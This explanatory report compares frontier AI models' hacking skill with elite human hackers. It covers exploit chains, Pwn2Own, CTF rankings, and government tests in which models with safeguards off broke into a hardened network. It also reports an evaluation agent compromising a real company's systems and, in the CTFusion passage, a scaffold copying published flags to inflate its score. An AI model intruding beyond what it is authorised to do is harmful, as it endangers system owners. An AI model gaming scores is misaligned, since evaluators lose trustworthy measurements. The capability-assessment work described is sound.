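# How Frontier AI Hacking Skill Compares with the Best Human Hackers

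## What hacking consists of and who counts as elite

Hacking means making a computer system do something its owner does not allow, such as running an outsider's program or giving up private files. Criminals and state intelligence services hack for gain, while security researchers and hired testers do it so that weaknesses can be fixed before they do harm. The most capable large language models, called frontier models, can now do part of this work on their own. People disagree about whether these models match the best human hackers or mainly make routine hacking faster and cheaper. Part of this disagreement is over what is being compared, because hacking covers several kinds of work and "the best human hackers" can mean a lone contest champion or an intelligence agency.

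### From a flaw to control of a machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make the system do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to take control, gain access or steal. Someone who has found a vulnerability can still be far from having a working exploit.

Suppose the browser code that draws web pages sets aside a block of memory for a picture. When the page deletes the picture, the browser releases the block for other uses. Because of a programmer's mistake, one part of the code keeps the old address and later reads from it as if the picture were still there. Nothing happens on most pages, but on one unusual page the browser finds nonsense at that address and the tab crashes.

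Finding a flaw like this may take little thought, because testers can run programs called fuzzers, which feed software millions of malformed inputs and log the ones that break it. But the flaw alone only lets the attacker crash the tab. To get further, the attacker must control what the released block of memory contains when the browser reads it, so that the browser acts on the attacker's data instead of crashing. Modern systems have defences against this. Address space layout randomisation moves code and data to unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker often needs a second flaw that leaks an address. Data execution prevention stops the processor from running data as code, so the attacker has to repurpose the browser's existing code. An exploit that overcomes both gives the attacker control of the renderer, the process that draws the page.

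The browser confines the renderer to a sandbox, a set of restrictions that keep it away from the user's files and other programs. Escaping the sandbox takes another flaw, either in the more privileged part of the browser or in the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the escape yields only an ordinary user's rights, the attacker needs one more flaw to gain an administrator's rights and control the machine, a step called privilege escalation. Each link in this chain must also work reliably. If four links each work 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain works about 66% of the time.

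Finding the flaw required noticing a wrong assumption in a very large body of code. Exploiting it required exact knowledge of how one version of one program arranges its memory, and the patience to make a fragile exploit reliable. Some people are good at one of these tasks and mediocre at the other.

Prize money follows the same steps. The contest Pwn2Own pays for working exploits against current products. It is run by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to the makers. The rules for Berlin in May 2026 offered $75,000 for control of Google Chrome's renderer alone, $125,000 for an entry that also raised its privileges through the Windows kernel, and $175,000 for one that escaped the sandbox. Entrants prepare their exploits in advance, but an exploit can still fail on stage. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Two Results*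 (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) lists a team from Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, that could not get its exploit for Apple Safari's renderer to work.

Hackers also exploit flaws other than memory errors. At the same event, Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese security firm DEVCORE escaped Microsoft Edge's sandbox by chaining four logic bugs (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). In a logic bug, the program runs as written but a rule in its code is wrong, so memory protections do little to prevent an attack.

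### From one machine to a network

Most serious attacks extend beyond one machine. The attacker first studies the target (reconnaissance), then gains a foothold through an exploit or a stolen password. The attacker then gains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine, and finally reaches the goal, such as a database or control of a factory. Each stage can fail separately. Cybernews' *Hackers crack Samsung Galaxy S26 with single email in zero-day attack* (2026) reports that Ikotas Labs, a Japanese security company, used a chain of four flaws to run its own code on a Samsung Galaxy S26 phone in October 2026 by sending one email. The company said it held a separate chain for raising privileges afterwards.

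How much credit an attack deserves depends equally on what the attacker knew beforehand and how well the target was defended. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. An N-day is public and patched, but still open on machines that lack the patch. Exploiting an N-day can take real skill, but the patch shows roughly where the flaw was. A novel attack uses a flaw, technique or route that nobody had already published or planted for a test. A hardened target has current defences that an old server with a default password lacks, such as sandboxes, memory protections, strict access control and monitoring.

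Organisations run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Researchers more often use a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises. Ranges are safe and repeatable, but their builders usually plant a way in. Getting through a planted route shows that an attacker can find and follow it, but this demonstrates less skill than finding a way into a network its defenders believed was secure.

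A language model on its own only produces text. To hack, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and sub-agents. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes the scaffolds that contest players build. These download the problem and give the model standard hacking tools inside an isolated machine. One agent plans, others carry out commands, another checks whether the evidence supports the claimed result, and a written record keeps them from repeating failed ideas. A model's score depends on its set-up. In tests from April 2026 that Shapira cites, Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 52% of 200 puzzles in Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with security tools, and 42.5% in a plainer system. Testers may also run a model with safeguards off, meaning without the refusals and filters that public users encounter.

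### Contests and bounties

Much of the public evidence about hacking skill comes from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which hackers solve security puzzles, or attack each other's systems, to obtain secret strings called flags. In the puzzle style, organisers build small programs, websites or encrypted messages with a deliberate weakness, and obtaining the flag proves that a team has exploited it. Every puzzle has a solution, whereas a researcher looking for zero-days may spend a month on a program that turns out to have no exploitable weakness.

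CTFs vary enormously in difficulty. PicoCTF is for high-school pupils, while PlaidCTF and the qualifying round for the CTF at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, draw some of the strongest teams in the world. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, entered Claude in seven contests in 2025. Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams at PicoCTF, in the top 3%, and a few weeks later solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. Those models are long out of date, but the difference in difficulty between contests is a good reason to ask which CTF a claim refers to.

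Old puzzles also become less useful as tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a product to promote, but a test does stop separating strong competitors from elite ones once many of them reach the maximum score.

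In an attack-and-defence CTF, each team runs its own copy of the same flawed services, repairs that copy and attacks the other teams' copies. Opponents react, and teams lose points for careless repairs. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held such a contest for seven machines with no human operators. Shapira recounts that a machine could lose points if it blocked an attack by breaking the service it was protecting.

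A bug bounty is a payment a company offers to outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its systems. The company specifies which systems are in scope, usually pays more for more serious flaws, and usually pays only the first person to report each one. Bounties are more realistic than puzzles because the software is real and nobody planted the flaws. But a hunter can do well by finding many modest flaws in lightly tested websites, without ever writing a browser exploit.

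### Who counts as elite

For comparison with AI, an elite hacker is someone at the level of leading CTF finalists, developers of browser exploits or the operators of top state services. These people do different jobs. CTF finalists work quickly across many fields. Over a weekend, a team may face cryptography, web applications and compiled programs that it has never seen, which its members divide among themselves. Exploit developers study one product in depth, sometimes for years, without knowing whether it has a usable flaw. Some of their work never becomes public because governments and police forces buy it. Ikotas Labs presented its phone attacks partly as proof that a Japanese company could supply remote phone analysis for criminal investigations. State operators need technical skill too, but they must also choose the right target and stay undetected inside it for months.

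Pwn2Own comes closest of the public contests to testing novel attacks on hardened targets. The 2026 Berlin rules required flaws that neither the maker nor the organiser knew of. Entries had to defeat the target's memory protections and, except in categories with different rules, escape any sandbox. A contestant had three ten-minute attempts, and most exploits had to run without help once launched. If the maker already knew of a flaw, the organisers called it a collision, and the team could expect a smaller prize. According to the final tally that Childs published, the event paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days, and DEVCORE won with 50.5 points against 25 for the runner-up.

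Pwn2Own is still an imprecise standard for human skill. Targets range from Microsoft's Hyper-V, which carried a $250,000 prize in Berlin, to an NVIDIA software tool with a $20,000 prize, so winners' achievements can differ greatly. The ten-minute limit covers only the demonstration, and nobody records the weeks or years of preparation. At the Irish edition in October 2026, teams broke into 51 of 63 targets (81%), according to Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026), but that rate counts only attacks that experts had already finished and chosen to bring. Experts who set out to break into a phone surely end up with a working exploit much less often.

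The ranking also covers only those whom the organisers admit. Pwn2Own Berlin filled up a week before it began, and Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) describes one researcher who had spent three weeks trying to register. For Ireland, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) announced a cap of 80 entries and a new requirement that entrants have already earned $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative, with room for up to ten newcomers. Prize money is also a poor guide to skill, because a random draw sets the order of attempts and only the first success against a target earns the full sum, although later successes still earn full points.

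By 2026, some of the humans in the comparison were using AI themselves, so a contest result from that year may not measure unaided human skill. DEVCORE's *Why AI Still Needs the Hacker's Mind* (2026) credits AI with a supporting role in finding a Microsoft Exchange flaw, which the team found in one week by building on Tsai's years of work on that product. DEVCORE says it found the Edge chain without AI. The firm sells the services of human experts, so it has an interest in making AI's role look small, and outsiders cannot check how the work was done.

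### Four yardsticks and four measures

When someone says that a model hacks as well as a human, they may mean a typical professional, the best individual in a sample, the best team, or the best organisation, with its specialists, private tools and months to work. The best of twelve volunteers is probably much less skilled than the best hackers in the world.

Comparisons also commonly use four measures: rank, success rate, time and cost. Rank depends on who else competes and which teams the organisers count. In a March 2025 contest between AI agents and human teams, the best agent came 20th. As Shapira notes, that put it in the top 5% of the 403 teams that registered, but only in about the top 13% of the 158 that solved anything. Many teams can also tie for the top score. At a San Francisco contest in 2026, an AI system took first place among 688 teams, but 16 teams shared the maximum score.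 Success rate, the share of tasks solved, depends on how hard the tasks are and how many tries each competitor gets. Time may leave out preparation, and cost may leave out failed attempts or the salaries of the engineers who built the scaffold.

A hypothetical contest shows how the choices interact. A hundred professionals working alone and ten teams of five have ten hours to solve 20 new puzzles. Afterwards, a specialist firm puts 30 people on the same puzzles for a month. Human labour costs $100 an hour.

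| Competitor | Puzzles solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical professional | 6 | 10 hours | $1,000 |
| Best individual | 14 | 10 hours | $1,000 |
| Best team | 18 | 10 hours | $5,000 |
| Best organisation | 20 | 1 month | $480,000 |
| AI model | 14 | 1 hour | $300 |

The model solves more than twice as many puzzles as the typical professional. It matches the success rate of the best individual, is ten times faster and costs less than a third as much. But if six of the ten teams solved more than 14 puzzles, the model shares seventh place in the contest and is even further behind the firm. Its maker could then truthfully say that it equals the best human in the field, even though most of the teams beat it.

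The table also doesn't show whether the model would have solved the remaining six puzzles with the other nine hours. Extra time helped Claude little at an invitation-only contest for technology companies in June 2025. According to Anthropic, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and stood fourth among about 180 teams, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

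## Three views of how AI compares with the best hackers

Between 2025 and 2026, AI companies, government agencies and security firms published many judgements of how well frontier models hack. These fall roughly into three views. The parity view is that the best models now match or exceed elite hackers at the technical core of hacking. The speed-up view is that models mainly make known kinds of work faster, cheaper and more widely available. The operations view is that technical skill is only part of what elite operators do, so tests of it cannot show parity. One organisation can hold more than one of these views.

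### The parity view

The case for parity is that the best models now match elite hackers, at least in the technical core of the work. Elite hackers are rare because few people can find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and build an exploit that gets past its protections. The best models now do this with little or no human help.

OpenAI made the most formal claim about what models can do when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level it had given no earlier model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches that level if it can either build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The company's evidence included expert-led tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an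 attack that escaped the sandbox.

Neither condition involves a comparison with human hackers. OpenAI uses the threshold to decide how much protection a model needs, so the rating describes how dangerous Astra could be, however many people could do the same. It supports a claim of parity with elite hackers only if nobody else can do what Astra did. This is plausible for the browser attack, because Pwn2Own's organisers would be unlikely to offer such large prizes for sandbox escapes if many people could produce them. But OpenAI gave no success rate, running time or cost for Astra's browser chain when it announced the rating.

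Anthropic had made a similar case in April 2026 for its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directs it to. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

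Carlini and colleagues chose zero-days, flaws that nobody had found before, as their test because a model may remember the solution to a published flaw from its training data. They add that experts have audited the most important programs so often that almost all the trivial flaws are gone, so the remaining ones should be hard to find.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unpatched flaws and exploits so it could later prove it already had them. Carlini and colleagues also lead with a comparison between Mythos Preview and an earlier Claude model that almost never managed to write an exploit by itself. Mythos Preview's large improvement over that model doesn't show how it compares with human hackers.

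OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they describe, and each has a programme that gives selected defenders access to them. Alarming claims about a model's abilities can help sell both the model and the programme. But the Critical rating also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and has none to sell. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models, with safeguards off, broke into a hardened test network that had no planted way in. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), which quotes the institute's technical report, says AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour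 on any of its earlier test networks.

The institute's staff had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, and chief executive Henry de Zoete said he had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

This is the best independent support for the parity view, because an attacker cannot solve such a network by recognising a familiar puzzle and recalling its answer, though combining familiar techniques in a new way might still be enough. In AISI's comparison of three models, the Astra models did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, but the experiment does not establish how they would rank among human intruders.

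### The speed-up view

On the speed-up view, AI has mainly made hacking faster, cheaper and more widely available, while the most advanced work still depends on human skill. Holders of this view point out that most successful attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, such as old software and stolen passwords. AI helps attackers find and use those weaknesses, but so far it has not given them a new kind of attack.

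The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, makes most of this argument in its 2026 annual review. The agency had to help with 337 incidents in the year to 31 August 2026. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary by the trade association techUK. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attackers exploiting applications exposed to the internet, tricking people with fraudulent messages, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote-access services. These figures come from ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

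Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said at the review's launch that the danger exists because attackers can now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Infosecurity Magazine reported his remarks in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC also expected AI to improve existing techniques without creating new routes of attack.

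Some practitioners agree. Tom Lovell, head of security services at Infinity Group, told ITPro that AI changes how quickly and cheaply attackers can look for openings. Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell said he was frustrated that default passwords and badly secured remote access were still being discussed. Both work for firms that sell security services and benefit when clients worry about basic weaknesses. The NCSC doesn't sell such services, but its job includes persuading organisations to fix the basics.

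Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and training, came to a similar view from contest results. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that in a 2025 contest, AI teams performed about as well as 403 human teams on simple, one-step problems, but humans did far better on the final multi-step ones. Hack The Box cited the result when it launched a commercial range for testing AI agents alongside people, so it has a commercial interest in the view that each needs the other. The models in that contest are also long out of date. Solving Zero Energy took many connected steps, so a general weakness at multi-step work no longer separates the best models from people. The contest is still a good reason not to infer elite skill from success on easy tasks.

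The NCSC's evidence is more recent and comes from real attacks, but it is better evidence of the threat than of the models' limits. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password has no reason to use a zero-day on the same target, even if an AI model could supply one. The period that the NCSC reviewed also ended one day before OpenAI announced Astra's rating, and Anthropic had initially released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners and open-source developers, so few of the attackers in the NCSC's records are likely to have had either model.

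Requiring a new class of attack also sets a very high standard. A researcher who finds and exploits a new memory error in a browser has carried out a novel attack, but memory errors are an old class. Much of the work that wins prizes at Pwn2Own would fail the NCSC's test too. Models could therefore be doing work that only elite hackers could do before, even without producing a new class of attack.

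AI could still do harm if the speed-up view is right. Horne warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", and his agency thinks that financially motivated criminals are highly likely to use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. If an attack becomes cheap enough, people who could never afford it before can try it on thousands of targets.

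### The operations view

An elite operator in a state service has to get into a live organisation, avoid or outrun its defenders, and reach a goal that matters to the service. Most tests of AI measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws, but leave out much of the rest of this job. Doing very well on them is therefore not enough to show that a model matches such an operator.

AISI and the NCSC both make this argument about the Zero Energy result. AISI says a real attacker would still have to gain initial access and "avoid or outpace" any security team watching, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned in an agency blog post that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He added that it gives no evidence that a model could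 evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

They are cautious because of how the test was designed. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no real users or cloud services, and no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. In its earlier assessment, the NCSC made the related judgement that in the near term only highly capable states, with money, good training data and expertise, would be able to use AI fully in advanced operations.

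This argument limits what anyone can conclude from a test, but it does not show that a model would fail outside one. AISI left out some things that would make an attack harder, above all defenders. Other omissions may have made the simulated network harder to enter than a real one, because real organisations have old machines that nobody remembers and employees who click on bad links. Haigh himself noted that the test network may be more secure than many live ones. AISI also thinks that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results, so the tests may understate what the models can do.

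The argument also applies only to some elite hackers. Someone can win a browser category at Pwn2Own, and be respected for the exploit, without showing that they can hide in a ministry's network for six months. The absence of defenders in a test therefore hardly matters when comparing a model with the best exploit developers, but it is a serious gap when comparing it with the operators of a top intelligence service.

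### Where the views are compatible

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. For example, a criminal group might use a very capable model to search a list of 5,000 companies, find 300 that have not installed a patch released two months earlier, and break into 40 of them in a weekend. The NCSC would correctly record 40 attacks through a familiar weakness, carried out faster and more cheaply than before. The same model might also be able to write a new browser exploit, but because the group didn't need one, an investigator who saw only the 40 attacks could not tell whether the model had that ability.

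The parity and operations views can also both be true, because the first concerns the technical core of hacking and the second concerns the whole job. A model might equal the best exploit developers and still be clumsy at espionage. AISI's statements fit both views. AISI describes the Astra models doing security research of a kind it had not seen before, and it also lists what they would still have to do against a defended organisation.

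The NCSC holds both the speed-up view and the operations view, and its public tone changed within a month. In November 2026, its review of a year of real attacks stressed that AI was exposing old weaknesses. On 1 December, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh's post about AISI's test. The two don't contradict each other, because Haigh was responding to how newer models performed in a laboratory.

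The holders of these views also agree on more than the labels suggest. Anthropic claims that untrained engineers obtained working exploits overnight, and such wider availability is part of the speed-up view. The NCSC accepts that models find flaws at a scale people cannot match.

The parity and speed-up views still conflict over the hardest technical work. The parity view is wrong if elite hackers regularly do things that the best models cannot do at any price. If models can do nearly all of this work, even using only known techniques, then "mainly faster and cheaper" is too weak a description of them.

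### The questions that decide between them

One of the six questions that matter most for choosing between the views is what a ranking measures. A high place in a contest supports the claim of parity only if elite teams took part and some tasks were hard enough to separate elite teams from merely good ones. Otherwise, a model can reach the top by doing ordinary work very quickly, as the speed-up view predicts.

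Another question is whether the model works without an expert. People can choose the target, build the scaffold, guide the model during the attack and check its output. Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold and a prompt of about a paragraph, and say the model found almost all of the flaws without further human help. Professional reviewers then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers. Such checking only slightly reduces the credit the model deserves, but guidance during an attack would reduce it much more, because the expert might be supplying the crucial judgement. OpenAI's browser tests are hard to assess on this point because the company called them "expert-led" without explaining what the experts did. AISI gave its agents only an objective, so its result is better evidence of independent work. It did not measure how much the models could help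 a human attacker.

People also disagree about whether AI discovers flaws that experts missed or flaws that experts never had time to look for. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Someone who favours parity may take the flaw's age as a sign that it was too subtle for generations of reviewers. Someone who favours the speed-up view can reply that a cheap automated search reached code that no expert had studied closely. The flaw's age cannot settle this, because a flaw can survive either because it is subtle or because nobody looked closely. It would help to know how hard experts had searched the same code, and how often people and models independently report the same flaw. A direct comparison would give skilled researchers and a model the same program and the same budget.

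The parity view depends heavily on whether models can exploit hardened targets, because crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's machine separate from another's, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI both report successful exploits against browsers and operating systems. It also matters which defences were on. AISI called its network hardened, but it had switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards login credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation. Success rates against current products with their normal defences would be much more informative than single successes.

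Skill in one type of attack may not carry over to others. The flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are mainly memory errors, partly because their team knows such errors well and partly because automatic tools can confirm them reliably. Reliable checking could matter a great deal for the model's success, because a model can fail hundreds of times and still succeed if a tool checks every attempt. Automatic checking helps less with logic bugs, because the attacker must work out which rule the program's designers got wrong. Success with memory errors therefore does not show that a model could produce an attack like Orange Tsai's on Microsoft Edge. Human experts specialise too, so a fair test would compare a model with the best specialist in each field. The model might match the specialists in some fields but not in others.

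Last, assessing parity with state operators requires knowing whether a model's skill holds up against active defence. Speed might partly make up for a lack of stealth, because an intruder who finishes quickly has less time in which to be caught. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice and respond. OpenAI reports that in 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations compromised the systems of a real company, the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident shows that AI agents can break into a live organisation, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they would succeed against prepared defenders. AISI plans to test its next version of Zero Energy from starting points both outside and inside the network. Running it with a human security team on duty would test the operations view more directly.

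## Whether contest rankings show top-level skill

AI agents began entering CTFs alongside human teams in 2025, and by 2026 they could win some. How much their ranks show about elite skill depends on who else entered and how hard the puzzles were. The contests with the strongest human competitors have produced the least evidence about AI.

### The 2025 tournaments

In March 2025, Hack The Box and Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set 20 puzzles for AI agents and human teams. Most were in cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code). The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reported that the agents in Palisade's tournaments beat most of their human competitors, but the best agent in the March contest came only 20th. Four of the seven agents that Palisade evaluated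 solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, according to Shapira, so their ranking relative to each other depended largely on speed.

A late start could lower a team's ranking. Anthropic's entry, Claude, finished 30th after the researcher in charge launched it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have finished 22nd if it had started on time, and would have kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. The one puzzle that no AI team solved was also the hardest for the human teams, only about 14% of which solved it.

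Palisade estimated that the agents could reliably solve puzzles that take a median human participant up to about an hour. This puts them above the typical contestant in a contest open to enthusiasts, but below the best teams.

The agents did much worse at Cyber Apocalypse, a larger and more varied Hack The Box contest. The best agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th of 8,129 teams, while the others solved between two and five. But the best agent's developers ran it for only three of the 72 hours, and it was 22nd when they stopped. Its final rank therefore understates what it could do, though 22nd may be too high because many human teams had hardly started by then.

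### CAI's five placings

That agent was CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, which also had the best AI result in the March tournament. The Spanish company Alias Robotics develops it. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call puzzle-style CTFs "a solved game for well-engineered AI agents" on the strength of five contests that year. They work for the company, and these are the results they report:

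| Contest | Teams | Best rank during contest | Final rank | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans (March) | 163 | 6th | 21st | 19 of 20 puzzles |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22nd | 859th | 30 of 77 flags |
| Dragos | over 1,200 | 1st | 6th | 32 of 34 puzzles |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14th | 21st | 58 puzzles |
| Neurogrid | 155, all AI | 1st | 1st | 41 of 45 flags |

Shapira puts CAI one place higher in the March contest. The Cyber Apocalypse figures agree with his, because some puzzles there held several flags.

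CAI's only overall win came in November 2025 at Neurogrid, where all the entrants were AI agents. Hack The Box gave the same puzzles to human teams in a separate contest. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), whose own agent came fifth, lists three puzzles that no AI agent solved, two that required exploiting a compiled program and one that required attacking a blockchain. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the top human team solved all 36 puzzles, including those three, while the best AI team solved 32, so AI was still behind the best human team in late 2025.

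More money might have narrowed the gap. 0ca started with a free model and tried OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex only on the last day, when it solved four more puzzles, two of them rated hard. 0ca's score also depended on some human help, although the entry is described as free of manual intervention. 0ca worked interactively with a model on five puzzles and urged agents that had given up to try something else.

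CAI came closest to beating strong human specialists at a 48-hour contest held by Dragos, an industrial security company, in October 2025. The contest's 34 puzzles were about the computers that control factories, power grids and similar facilities. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that CAI reached 10,000 points after 5.42 hours, about ten minutes before the fastest human team, and led between hours 7 and 8. The developers paused CAI at hour 24, as planned, and it finished sixth.

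The pause probably explains less of CAI's sixth place than it seems to. CAI had scored its last points at hour 20.3, and only two puzzles remained, both of which it had already failed to solve. No team solved the first, and only the top three teams solved the second, a compiled program worth 1,000 points. With another day, CAI might have solved the second, which it needed to reach the top three. The developers also used every available hint, which lost CAI points and may be why it ranked below two teams that had solved the same number of puzzles.

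CAI's developers say it reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the five elite human teams that finished above it. One of them, hxteam, took more than 20 hours, which made the average much slower, while the fastest was only about 3% slower than CAI. Yet hxteam finished second overall, so early speed did not reliably predict who would solve the hardest puzzles. People also fetched the puzzles for CAI, submitted its flags and gave it minor hints. Under this supervision, CAI equalled the fourth- and fifth-placed teams in a specialist field and finished one hard puzzle behind the best team.

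A similar problem affects the developers' account of Pointer Overflow, a 64-day contest. They entered CAI on day 51, and it earned 11,500 of a possible 16,000 points in 60 hours. They estimate that it would have reached the maximum after about 80 hours. This assumes that CAI would have solved the remaining 27% of the puzzles as quickly as the rest, but competitors usually leave the hard puzzles until last.

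### When many teams clear the board

By spring 2026, AI could solve every puzzle at moderately difficult contests. At that year's BSidesSF contest in San Francisco, 16 teams tied on the maximum score, and the top ten had fully automated their solving, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). At least 25 teams solved each puzzle, whereas only the winners had come close to solving everything in 2025, when the puzzles were not much harder. The firm's own player, who placed fifth playing alone in 2025, estimates that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

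Speed decided the order of the tied teams. The winner, Veria Labs, ran several models on each puzzle at once, and another model passed useful discoveries between them. AI matched the best teams present, but the organisers had designed the contest to be easy to medium in difficulty.

Unattended agents did not always reach the top of the rankings. Claw-Stack's *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* describes agents that ran for a day without human help at BearcatCTF 2026. By the developers' own account, they solved 40 of 44 puzzles and came 20th of 362 teams, far above a typical team.

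The results of Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, another team contest, are easy to misread. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had registered AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every puzzle, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. Half of all solves came within the first 13.8 hours, compared with 26 hours in 2024.

These figures do not show that agents caused the gains. Strong teams tend to adopt new tools early, and the 17 teams might have finished just as high without agents. The size of the board, the mix of puzzles, the entrants and their preparation also changed between years, and Hack The Box accepts that its data cannot separate these causes. The agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags. Agents may have contributed little, but this figure also excludes any solutions that players got from a chatbot and submitted from personal accounts.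 To measure the effect, an organiser would have to assign agents at random among comparable teams and give every team the same puzzles.

The benchmark ranked people who had varying amounts of AI help, so it does not show how an agent working alone compares with even a typical professional.

### Repeated attempts and recycled puzzles

Puzzle contests favor competitors that can make many attempts. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of solving a puzzle on each try, ten copies working independently have an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. The contest website immediately confirms a correct answer, but an intruder in a real network gets no such confirmation, and each failure may alert a defender.

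Human teams also divide up the work, but a team with enough money can start 30 more agents halfway through a contest, when it could not recruit 30 more experts. Include Security's player solved almost every BSidesSF puzzle with a Claude subscription that cost $100 a month, but was too slow to reach the top ten, where teams had several agents waiting for each new puzzle. Debono (2026) argues in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that puzzle leaderboards increasingly measure how much computing a team can buy. The security firm OtterSec, which published the piece, has set aside $100,000 for contests that try other ways of scoring.

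Extra attempts matter less once a model can solve most puzzles on the first try. Shapira cites Meta's tests of its model Muse Spark 1.1 on Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level puzzles from past contests. The model solved 92.9% with one attempt at each puzzle and 97.0% with ten.

Another weakness of scores on published puzzles is that the solutions may be public too. CTFusion, a project Shapira describes, tested three models on a public collection of old puzzles and in five live contests with new ones. The average success rate fell from 14.4% on the old puzzles to 6.3% on the new. With web search, one of the project's scaffolds raised its score on the old puzzles from 12.6% to 24.1%, and the logs contained 63 cases in which it had copied a published flag. The live puzzles may also have been harder. The low scores suggest that the models were far weaker than the best of 2026, but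 copying can inflate a strong model's score just as easily.

The puzzles at BSidesSF were new, so copying published flags cannot explain the results there. Familiarity with similar puzzles probably still helped. Include Security notes that easier puzzles are often small variations on old ones, and contestants have published many solutions that models can learn from.

### Puzzles that still resisted agents

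By mid-2026, AI had largely solved easy and medium puzzle contests, but not the hardest ones. In April 2026, Include Security wrote that agents working alone could not solve most of the puzzles at DEF CON or at hxp, another top-level contest. Players from Organizers, a semi-retired top team, told the firm that agents struggle where few published solutions exist, as with attacks on symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Agents also struggle with puzzles that require a deep understanding of poorly documented software, especially when the documentation contradicts the code. They have trouble with puzzles that depend on guesswork too, though human players generally dislike those as well.

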